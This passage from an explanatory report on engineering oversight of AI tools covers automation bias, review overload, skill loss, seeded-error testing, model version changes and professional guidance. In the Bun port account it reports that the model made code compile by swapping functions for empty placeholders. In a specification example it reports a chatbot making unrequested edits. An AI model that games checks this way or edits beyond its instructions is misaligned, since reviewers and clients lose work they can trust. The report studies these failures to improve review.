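In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether people catch more of an AI system's errors when it explains its answers. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI system recommended an answer each time. Some groups saw only the system's confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

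Many earlier experiments reported that explanations help, but they used systems much more accurate than the participants. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with help, while the system alone reached 87%. Anything that made people agree with the system more often would have improved their score. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the system was about as accurate as people, at 84% on their review task and 65% on their logic questions. They also paid a bonus that nobody could earn on the review task just by copying the system.

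On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the system's recommendation and confidence. With an explanation of the recommended answer, they scored 88%, which was not significantly different from 89%. Explanations written by a person did no better on the reviews, and explanations had no significant benefit on the other tasks either.

The averages combined two opposite effects. Explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, accuracy after a wrong recommendation rose by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the system's mistakes there obvious and learned to rely on it less.

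Explanations can lead reviewers to accept more of a tool's right results and also more of its wrong ones. These effects can cancel in an accuracy score but still matter in engineering. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 stress results, of which 840 are right. If explanations make reviewers accept an extra 2% of the right results and an extra 10% of the wrong ones, reviewers avoid about 17 needless reworks but let 16 more errors through. Their overall accuracy hardly changes, but an accepted error can break a part, whereas a needless rework takes a day.

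The participants were not engineers, and they spent about 17 seconds on each review. Engineers can check an explanation against physics, which should help. However, the participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, whereas an engineer may not find out for years, if ever. It therefore seems risky to assume that engineers would be much better at resisting a fluent explanation, such as the commentary a language model prints beside its calculation.

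Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the second most likely answer whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Similarly, a reviewer who asks a language model for the best argument against its own result may become more suspicious of it, but still has to work out the right answer.

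### When there is too much to review

The best recent figures on review volume come from software, where companies record every change and every review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI tools. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.)

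| | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull requests per active developer per month** | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| **Share with any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **Share with a written comment from a human reviewer** | about 39% | about 21% |
| **Share with an automated AI review** | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09 among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. Because the company also had more active developers, total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as much to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

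The percentages understate the shift, because for every 100 changes at the start there were 310 at the end. The number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people did more detailed reviewing than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

Reviewers treated AI-written changes at least as carefully as others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review. The labelled changes also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. The problem seems to have been the total volume of changes.

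The share of proposed changes that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and so did the share that reverted an earlier change. This is good evidence against a sudden wave of changes so bad that developers had to undo them. He et al. do not claim more, since such rates miss many defects, incidents and later maintenance problems.

Developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, and people may notice fewer faults when review is less thorough. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of them, for a revert rate of 1%. If the faulty share doubles to 4% and developers notice only a quarter, the revert rate is still 1%, but the number of unnoticed faults per 100 changes has tripled from one to three. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. Bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for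 all changes, but the data don't show whether they repaired old faults or new ones.

Flat revert rates would be even less reassuring for physical products. A software company can undo a change in minutes, but a bracket in service has to be recalled. Cracks may also take years to appear, long after reviewers have moved on to the tool's later designs.

Findings from open-source software are more mixed. In the projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examines, developers closed without an explicit review most changes written jointly by a person and an AI tool. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, possibly because a polished change no longer looks like a newcomer's work. For purely human work, the pattern was reversed. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that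 the gap in review rates between AI and other changes, typically about eight percentage points, disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that some people get less review whatever tools they use.

### An extreme case: the port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release Claude model to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, writes that the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and that the translation took 11 days. He supervised it alone, and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. This account is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which makes the model and owns Bun.

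The merged change added about a million lines. Sumner would have had to read 64 lines a minute, without sleeping, to read them all within the 11 days. Instead, he had copies of the model review the code and checked how well they did it. Up to 64 copies worked at once, with two reviewers for every copy that wrote code. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner read their findings to see whether they were catching real differences, and changed the instructions when he saw a repeated fault, such as when the model at one stage made code compile by replacing functions with empty placeholders. He also read a lot of the code beside the original and confirmed that the tests were really running.

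Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks that did not depend on the programming language. The translation passed all of them on six platforms before he merged it. By July, users and developers had found 19 new faults, all since fixed, while the new version had fixed 128 old ones. Most of the new faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction was inside a check that Rust removes from the released version, so it ran during development but not after release. A reviewer who compares two such passages side by side can easily miss the difference and approve the code.

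The 19 are only the known faults, so the figure has the same weakness as a revert rate. The case still shows that one person can supervise a very large amount of output if they have a working original, thorough tests, and a way to get corrections to users within days. An engineer working on a new bracket usually has none of these. If the same person had supervised 500 generated designs in 11 days, their signature would have given very little assurance that the designs were sound.

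### How reviewers lose skill, or never acquire it

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes the long-term problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events. They also lose skills they don't use, and they tend to have to take over at difficult moments. Bainbridge observed that the automatic systems of her time relied on operators who had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation would not have this experience. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most investment in training.

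The argument also applies to engineering, although an engineer can usually spend a week relearning a method, while a plant operator may have minutes to take over. But the engineer first has to notice that something is wrong, and this depends on skills that come from doing calculations. After the loss of Sleipner A, engineers could design the replacement with older hand methods because people still knew them.

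In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised trial of how AI assistance affects learning. They gave 52 software developers, most of them junior, tasks with a programming library they had not used before, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is close to what a reviewer does. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, but this difference could have been due to chance. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who let it write everything, but they chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

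This is the closest evidence for engineering because the participants were learning a professional tool. But it covers only one session and a quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last or grow over a year at work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger trial with a similar result, in which about 1,000 school students practised mathematics with or without an AI tutor. Those with the tutor did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse in a later exam without it.

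The evidence on experienced people is weaker. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In 1,443 examinations done without the system, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

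The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a fast visual skill that doctors use many times a day, more like an inspector's search for cracks than an engineer's choice of loads. The study is a good reason to monitor experienced reviewers, but it does not predict how quickly a structural engineer would lose judgement.

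Who does the work and who comments on it may matter more than whether people use AI at all. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations across most of the measures, a large effect. Empathic communication is very different from stress analysis, but a company could still have junior engineers write a calculation first and then ask a language model to criticise it. The reviewer would then also have an independent calculation to compare with the model's own answer.

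### Estimating first and calculating independently

The simplest defence against anchoring is to write down an estimate before looking at the tool's answer. The reviewer of a floor beam could note that they expect a bending moment of about 45 kilonewton-metres at the middle and want an explanation for anything outside 35 to 55. If the tool then reports 15, the reviewer has to explain the difference or reject the result. The reviewer has to write down the range beforehand because it is easy to decide afterwards that 15 was plausible.

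Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested similar measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. They compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by asking for a decision before showing the AI system's advice. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that asks reviewers to decide first can expect complaints and pressure to drop the step. The experiment did not involve engineers, but deciding first takes only a few minutes and carries little risk.

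In an independent calculation, a second engineer works from the original requirements without seeing the first result, so that result cannot anchor them. This can expose wrong loads or supports as well as wrong arithmetic, and it keeps engineers in practice. Support for the method comes mostly from the logic of independent checks, along with cases such as the Sleipner platform, where recalculation exposed the error only after the platform sank.

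Most companies can't recalculate everything, so they may want to recalculate a random sample. Suppose 10 of 200 calculations are wrong and an engineer repeats 20. The sample has a 66% chance of including at least one wrong calculation. If only one of the 200 is wrong, the chance falls to 10%. Sampling can show that a tool or a team has a general problem, but it does little to protect any particular part. Calculations where an error could kill someone need an independent check every time.

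A related measure is to do some jobs without the tool. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists as a well-established finding on monitoring that intermittently returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. A design team could analyse every tenth bracket conventionally from the start. One in ten is only a guess, because the experiments concerned people who watch automatic systems.

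### Seeding known errors

If a reviewer has approved 200 results in a row, the tool may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped checking carefully. A company can tell these apart by adding known errors to the results and counting how many the reviewer finds.

Suppose a team has 400 calculations to review. An engineer who isn't reviewing them makes a copy of the set, plants one error in each of 20 calculations, and keeps a sealed list. The reviewers find 15 of the planted errors and 12 genuine ones. Their detection rate is

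15 / 20 = 75%,

so if genuine errors are equally hard to find, the estimated number of genuine errors is

12 / 0.75 = 16.

About four genuine errors probably remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 planted errors. The 95% interval for the detection rate is 51% to 91%, which corresponds to a total of 13 to 24 genuine errors, with one to 12 still undiscovered.

The kind of error matters too. Suppose half of the planted errors were slips in units and the other half were wrong assumptions, such as a rigid support where the real one can rotate. The reviewers found all ten slips but only five of the wrong assumptions. Of the 12 genuine errors they found, four were slips and eight were wrong assumptions. The estimate is now

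4 / 1.0 + 8 / 0.5 = 20,

so about eight genuine errors remain, and all of them are probably wrong assumptions. The team should go back over the assumptions in all 400 calculations, and needn't check the units again.

A company that plants errors to measure how well its reviewers catch them needs to make those errors realistic. Misplaced decimal points are easy to invent and easy to find, so a test full of them would make the reviewers look better than they are. Good choices are errors the tool made in earlier projects, including ones that a reviewer missed at the time. The company must also keep planted errors out of its products. It should build only from the original files, after copying in the corrections to genuine errors, and account for every planted error before release.

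Seeded errors can also keep reviewers attentive, because searching feels less pointless when it sometimes finds something. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automatic adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although some overreliance remained. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent automation bias, so experiencing a failure seems to work better than hearing that failures are possible. The experiment was small, and it tested failures during training, not errors planted in daily work.

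If managers use the results of planted-error tests to rank or punish reviewers, the reviewers will have good reason to look for signs of planting instead of signs of error. It is more useful to treat a low detection rate as a fault in the process and find out whether the reviewers lacked time, information or practice.

### Limiting the load

None of these measures works if reviewers don't have time for them. Suppose a reviewer has 30 hours a week and a proper review takes 90 minutes, which allows 20 reviews a week. If a design generator helps the team produce 60 designs a week, the company can give each one 30 minutes, leave 40 unreviewed, or let a queue build up. After ten weeks, the queue would contain 400 designs, or 20 weeks of work. Under that pressure, reviews tend to get shorter without anyone deciding to shorten them.

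He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as production, with targets for how much people review and how thoroughly. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. That decision can depend on how the tool's use is classified. Early concepts that will get a full analysis later may need only automated checks, while a result that sets a wall thickness waits until someone has the 90 minutes to review it.

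There is less direct evidence for any particular limit on how many calculations a person should review in a day, although Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about competing tasks supports giving reviewers uninterrupted time. A company can find a limit by planting known errors at different workloads and measuring the share that reviewers catch. Suppose every calculation contains one error, and a reviewer finds 80% of the errors at four reviews a day but only 50% at eight. Doubling the load then raises the number of errors caught from 3.2 to 4 a day, but raises the number missed from 0.8 to 4.

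## Controlling a tool that changes after approval

Test evidence applies only to the exact version of the tool that was tested, with the same settings, data and prompts. Old results may still be a fair guide after a change, but someone has to check whether they are.

| What changes | Example | What the old evidence may no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | The company retrains its surrogate with 500 new simulations | Accuracy on any bracket, including kinds the new data don't cover |
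| **Supplier's version** | A host changes a language model's weights or hardware but keeps its name | Behaviour under a name that looks the same |
| **Availability** | The supplier retires a model and names a replacement | How well the company's prompts work |
| **Prompts or connected software** | An engineer rewrites the instruction about units, or installs a new finite element program | Whether the whole chain still gives the right number |
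| **The work itself** | A team that designed steel brackets starts on aluminium ones | Accuracy on the new jobs, although the tool is the same |

### The withdrawal of GPT-5.5

OpenAI set 14 October 2026 as the date for removing its model GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex for subscribers. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*, the model remains available through the API, which lets a company's own programs call it. An engineer who checks calculations in a chat window can therefore lose the model while a colleague in the same office whose script calls the API keeps it.

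A menu option can also keep its name when the model behind it changes. ShaggyBeats complained about this on OpenAI's forum in *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, and a reply explained that the Medium, High and Extra High settings now ran on GPT-5.6 Sol on eligible plans. If an engineer's calculation file says only "ChatGPT, Medium", a later reader can't tell from it which model was used.

API customers get more warning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice of six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster withdrawal. OpenAI may withdraw preview models with about two weeks' notice. The version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 shuts down on 11 December 2026, 16 months later. Many bridges and aircraft take longer than that to design, so a team that relies on a hosted model should expect to replace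 it during the project.

The supplier's other services can disappear too. OpenAI plans to close its Evals testing platform and its storage for reusable prompts on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) also describe a plan to retire custom GPTs, which customers set up with their own instructions, and move them to a different format. A company therefore needs its own copies of its prompts and test cases.

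### What happens to answers that used to be right

A new version usually scores higher on average, but it can fail on cases that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measure this with the negative flip rate:

NFR = P(new version wrong | old version right).

One study covered updates to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old version had solved between 43 and 125 of the cases analysed, depending on the update. The new version failed on 10 to 17 of those, so every update broke at least 8% of the working answers. In one problem, n cars drive towards n others, and the program must count the collisions. The old model correctly gave n × n. The new one gave n(n − 1)/2, which is the number of pairs within a single group.

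These were small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each had one attempt per problem without a reasoning phase. The rates for large current models could be much lower. The result is still a good reason to look at individual cases as well as the average.

Sheng and Lu also looked for ways to predict which answers an update would break. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often on code and harder mathematics. No method was best for every update. They showed that a program could send the riskiest cases back to the old model, but this requires the old model to be available and uses internal data that closed hosted models don't expose.

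The effect of an update can depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined six families of models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. One of its two prompts produced many more lost answers than the other in nearly every family. A supplier's comparison of two versions is therefore weak evidence of how the update will work with a company's own prompt.

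Changing only the prompt can do similar damage. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) counts repaired and broken answers separately, because they can cancel out in the average. If a new prompt repairs six of 100 calculations and breaks five, accuracy rises by one percentage point, but 11 results have changed. The company should keep the old prompt if the six repaired errors were in rounding and the five new ones are missing loads.

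Providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve models, over more than four months. A shift in the probabilities a model gave to its first word or word fragment indicated a change. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. The providers did not confirm the individual changes, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. A shift in probabilities doesn't show that the answers got worse.

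### Fixing the version and testing it again

The first control is to prevent the configuration from changing unless the company decides to change it. For a surrogate on its own computers, the company can store the weights, software, settings and training data together. For a hosted model, it can call a dated version instead of a general name that the supplier can redirect, but this gives only partial protection. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists numerical precision, caching, routing and hardware among the things that can change while an endpoint appears to work normally. Running an open-weight model locally gives much firmer control, but the company then has to maintain it.

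Next, the company needs a private set of test cases with known answers, taken from its own work. The set should include cases the tool has gotten wrong before, cases near the edge of its domain of validity, and cases where a mistake could injure someone. As with the first tests, neither the supplier nor the engineers who write the prompts should be able to tune the tool to these cases.

The company then reruns the set at every change. *AI Assurance* (2026) rates changing the model and the prompt at the same time as the riskiest kind of change, and recommends testing each change separately before testing them together. An engineer can run the new model with the old prompt first, then change the prompt. If the old model is being retired, the engineer has to do this during the notice period, while both versions still run. Because a language model's answers vary, the engineer also needs to run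 each case several times.

### How many cases a retest needs

Suppose a tool has been wrong on 1% of cases and the company wants to know whether an update has raised this to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The number of independent cases is about

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 0.01 and 0.02, this gives

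n = (0.164 + 0.118)² / 0.01² ≈ 800.

In 800 cases, a tool with a 1% error rate makes eight errors on average, and one with 2% makes 16. If the company rejects the update at 13 or more errors, it will wrongly reject an unchanged tool about 6% of the time and catch the doubled rate about 81% of the time. (Errors come in whole numbers, so no limit gives exactly 5%.)

The calculation treats the old rate of 1% as known. If the company also has to estimate that rate by testing, it needs about 1,800 cases for each version. Detecting a larger rise, from 1% to 5%, takes only about 100 cases.

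A firm that produces 20 checked results a week would need 40 weeks to collect 800. It can do several other things instead:

- **Compare the versions case by case.** Both versions solve the same 60 difficult problems, and an engineer examines every difference. If an update breaks 10% of thin-wall calculations, 30 thin-wall cases have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. The firm doesn't have to prove that the overall rate has risen before it investigates.
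- **Compare the numbers as well as the verdicts.** If the new surrogate predicts stresses 3% lower on nearly every bracket, that is visible in a few dozen cases, even if none has yet crossed the limit that counts as an error.
- **Change tools between projects.** The firm finishes a job with the version it tested, if the supplier allows this.
- **Check every output.** A hand calculation of the shear force in a wall is equally useful whichever version produced the design.

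The last option is probably best for a very small firm if a good check exists, because it depends least on the tool's record.

### Watching inputs and errors in use

In the earlier example, the surrogate underestimated the stress in 12% of thin-walled brackets and in none of the thick-walled ones. If thin-walled brackets go from 25% to 60% of the work, the expected overall rate of underestimates rises from 3% to 7.2%, although the tool hasn't changed. The company can notice the change in its work before anyone finds an error by recording the wall thickness, load and material of each job and comparing them with the test cases.

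Automatic detectors of unfamiliar inputs help, but they can miss some. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only the aspects of the data that its training task requires. If a new object differs in some other way, the detector may classify it as familiar. For example, a surrogate trained only on steel brackets may have no input for the material, so it could not distinguish an aluminium bracket from a steel one of the same shape.

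Errors in use are found only when somebody checks, so the company should count corrections at every acceptance check and keep recalculating a random sample. It also needs to allow for false alarms. If it runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on new cases every month, an unchanged tool has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. The company should therefore investigate an alarm before concluding that the tool has changed.

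For hosted models, rerunning a full test set every day can cost too much. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that one project monitored five models this way and stopped after 40 days because of the cost. The paper's own method uses only the first word of each reply. Leshin and colleagues sample replies to a fixed set of prompts at intervals and test whether their distribution has shifted. A company could run a cheap check such as one of these every day and rerun its private test set only when the check finds a change.

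### Keeping a way back

The company needs a fallback in case an update fails. For a local surrogate, this can be the stored earlier version, as long as somebody has confirmed that it still runs. After a supplier retires a hosted model, the fallback is usually a conventional method, which requires a software licence and people who still know how to use it. The company should decide beforehand which results trigger the switch to the fallback and who can order it. After the switch, engineers also have to find and recheck the calculations already done with the faulty version.

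### When a tool learns from its own designs

When a company retrains a tool on its finished projects, the training data may include the tool's own predictions. Suppose a surrogate predicts a peak stress of 180 megapascals for a bracket, and the true value is 240. The bracket never carries its full load, so it doesn't break, and the company adds it to the training data with the predicted value of 180. The next version learns to repeat the error, and a test against the company's records would not reveal it because the records contain the same wrong value.

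Even if the values are correct, the data may become less varied. Suppose a generator draws wall thicknesses from a normal distribution, and the company refits that distribution each round to 50 of the generator's own designs. With the usual maximum-likelihood formula, each refit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/50, so it roughly halves after 34 rounds, even though nobody preferred one thickness to another. The company would gradually lose the unusual designs it needs to test edge cases. If it stores only accepted designs, the data will also contain few examples of failure.

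To limit these effects, the company can record the source of every value and train the tool only on results from simulations or physical tests. It can also include rejected designs in the training data and keep a test set that the tool did not help create.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Once the duty applies, developers will have to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. An office tool for designing brackets will often fall outside the high-risk category, but the precaution is just as sensible there.

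### How regulators treat continued learning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. A manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can update AI software without a new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application. Ropes & Gray (2024) note that these plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to change over time. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

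The EU AI Act has a similar rule. Under Article 43, a provider can specify future changes to a learning system at the first assessment. Those changes then do not count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, is more cautious. It has so far concentrated on models that developers train and freeze before approval, and it does not appear to offer a route like the FDA's for systems that learn in service. EASA lists adaptivity among the issues its AI trustworthiness framework must address. It is basing its rules on a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a second proposal planned for 2026 will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

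The two approaches differ partly in timing, and the FDA's does not permit unlimited learning either. Both require the manufacturer to provide evidence for a version, or for a defined set of changes, before people depend on it.

These rules cover AI in products, but a design office can borrow the FDA's format for its own tools. For the bracket surrogate, the plan might allow retraining twice a year on new simulations of steel brackets within the existing ranges. Each new version would have to pass the private tests, with no underestimate above 5% on the thick-walled brackets the company uses it for. A new material, a different simulator or a wider range of loads would need new approval.

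## What an engineer must know and record before signing

An engineer who signs a drawing or calculation takes personal responsibility for it, whatever tools helped produce it. The engineer can't justify signing by inspecting a learned tool's inner workings, so they need to know the tool's limits, how it fails, and how an error would affect people.

### Limits, failure modes and impacts

A tool's limits are the conditions in which it is valid and its known accuracy in those conditions. The company's own tests are the best source, but the supplier knows what the training data contained. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101* (Longo, Shannon and colleagues, 2026), a guide for Ontario's engineers, gives the example of a tool that predicts the remaining fatigue life of steel bridge members. Its training data may come from only some types of bridge, load and climate. The guide says an engineer should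 find out which, compare the predictions with known inspection results, and express each prediction as a range before deciding whether to restrict traffic.

A supplier may refuse to share its training data because competitors could use it. The engineer can then ask for less, such as the smallest and largest wall thickness, the materials, the simulator's mesh settings and the errors on held-out families. If the supplier refuses that too, the company has to find the limits by testing, and should treat anything untested as outside the domain of validity, even if the brochure includes it.

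Failure modes are the kinds of errors a tool makes, including whether they come with a warning. A script may stop with an error message, or it may run to completion and produce a part with a hole in the wrong place. Suppose one tool fails on 5% of jobs but gives an error message in nine out of ten of those failures, and another fails on 1% of jobs and never gives a message. The first fails silently on 0.5% of jobs and the second on 1%, so the first may be safer even though it fails more often.

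Knowing the failure mode also helps an engineer choose the right check. In another example from Longo and colleagues, a trainee asks a chatbot to adapt a standard specification to a project. A senior engineer checks the project-specific sections and approves the document. But the chatbot has also altered a standard passage that should never change, and the error leads to a change order and an upset client. An engineer who knew that chatbots sometimes make unrequested edits could have run an ordinary file comparison and seen every change.

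The engineer learns how the tool can fail from the company's log of past errors, from other users and from the supplier's list of known faults. If the supplier publishes no such list, the company should assume the tool has faults the company hasn't heard about yet, and plan its own tests accordingly.

The impacts to record are who could be harmed, how soon, and whether anyone can undo the harm. The supplier can't help much because it doesn't know where the part will be used. The engineer has to use the hazard analysis and ask the client and the people who will operate and maintain the product. If the client won't explain how a part will be used, the engineer can either sign only for stated loads and conditions or decline the work.

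The longer an error takes to cause harm, the more chances there are to catch it. Suppose a crack takes 18 months to grow from detectable to dangerous, and each inspection finds 80% of such cracks. Yearly inspections guarantee only one chance, so they could miss 20%. Inspections every six months give three chances and would miss 0.8% if they were independent (0.2³ = 0.008). The actual miss rate may be higher, because the same inspector may overlook the same awkward corner each time.

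Correcting a drawing takes a day before manufacture and much longer afterwards, and nobody can reverse a death. It therefore makes sense to do the most thorough check while mistakes are still easy to correct.

### What professional bodies require

Professional bodies agree that the engineer remains responsible. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 people, including engineering leaders, public clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials, and reports that every group returned to this principle. Professional guidance differs more on what an engineer has to understand.

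Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, from July 2026, sorts uses into three tiers:

- **Low risk.** This covers formatting, clearer wording and summaries of non-critical information. A basic review is enough.
- **Medium risk.** This covers technical summaries, preliminary analysis and organising project information. A competent engineer reviews the output against known data, calculations or standards.
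- **High risk.** This covers anything that influences design decisions, safety-critical parts, compliance or formal sign-off. It needs formal verification and validation, traceable data and assumptions, and independent review.

The tiers are easy to apply, but only if someone recognises what a task can affect. The trainee's specification might have looked like a formatting job, but a changed sentence in it could alter what a contractor builds.

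The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applies the profession's code to particular situations. In its Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an environmental engineer used AI to draft a report and produce design documents for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the designs only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required.

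The board found the engineer's conduct unethical because the engineer had not kept "responsible charge" of the drafting tool and its output before sealing the documents. It did not object to the tool itself. NSPE defines responsible charge as active involvement from conception to completion, and reviewing finished drawings does not meet that definition. For a design generator, this suggests that the engineer should set the loads, constraints and acceptance criteria before the search begins.

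The board also criticised the engineer for uploading the client's information without permission. In its discussion, the board said that the AI contribution warranted disclosure, but it concluded that there was no duty to disclose unless the contract required it.

Canadian regulators differ on how well an engineer must understand an AI tool. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) sets the strictest requirement. Professional Engineers Ontario has adopted the text as a guideline and is also reviewing its code of ethics, partly to take account of AI. In Newfoundland and Labrador, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) expressly allows for tools whose internal logic nobody can inspect. Engineering New Zealand advises its members to treat AI like a junior colleague and states that AI cannot sign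 off work.

| | What the engineer must understand | What to record or disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers Europe | The work, "sufficiently", with a working understanding of the tool | AI use that influences technical decisions |
| NSPE | The output, with involvement from the start | Disclosure is good practice when AI plays a large part |
| Engineers and Geoscientists BC | In safety work, the processes and reasoning behind the output | Tool version, test cases, inputs and outputs |
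| PEGNL | The tool's suitability and limitations | Tool version, its role and the checks; disclosure if AI materially influenced the result |
| Engineering New Zealand | Enough to verify all key outputs | Where and how the engineer used AI |

### Does the engineer have to understand the tool or the output?

Engineers Europe advises engineers to approve only work that they "understand sufficiently" and can justify from established principles, evidence and standards. For the tool itself, the note requires only a working understanding of its typical strengths, limitations and areas of uncertainty. An engineer who knows the tool's record, the output and the problem can meet these requirements without interpreting the tool's weights.

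The British Columbia guideline is harder to satisfy. Under it, engineers should not rely on AI outputs where an error could harm people or the environment, unless they understand the "underlying processes and reasoning" that produced those outputs. Read literally, this would rule out neural networks even for ranking early concepts, because their own developers can't follow that reasoning. But the guideline also recommends running test cases through an AI tool and recording the results, which seems to allow evidence from testing. A more workable reading is that the engineer must understand the engineering reasons the result is right, such as how the load travels through a bracket. Engineers in British Columbia or Ontario who want to rely on this reading should ask their regulator first.

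The guideline also describes "static" AI, which does not change after training, as giving identical outputs for identical inputs. Language models with frozen weights often give different outputs for the same input, so it is safer to treat them as the guideline treats AI that keeps changing, whose outputs may need validation at every use.

PEGNL deals with the problem more directly, accepting that full verification of a language model may not be practical and expecting more human review and independent verification instead. It also asks for a reputable supplier with published commitments to responsible AI. Such commitments provide almost no evidence that the tool can calculate a bending moment, so most of the assurance has to come from the independent check.

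It is reasonable to require engineers to understand the output of most calculations, but they can't fully understand unexplained designs such as the generated radio chips. Engineers Europe's wording could allow them to approve such designs, since evidence can help to justify the work. NSPE's view that outputs "should be understood" is harder to reconcile with approval. How much an engineer needs to understand should probably depend on the possible harm and on maintenance, so a load-bearing bracket calls for more understanding than a replaceable chip.

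Engineers can test their understanding by trying to defend the result to a colleague without mentioning that the tool produced it. If their only argument is that the tool is usually right, they don't yet understand the work well enough to sign it.

### Who is liable when something goes wrong

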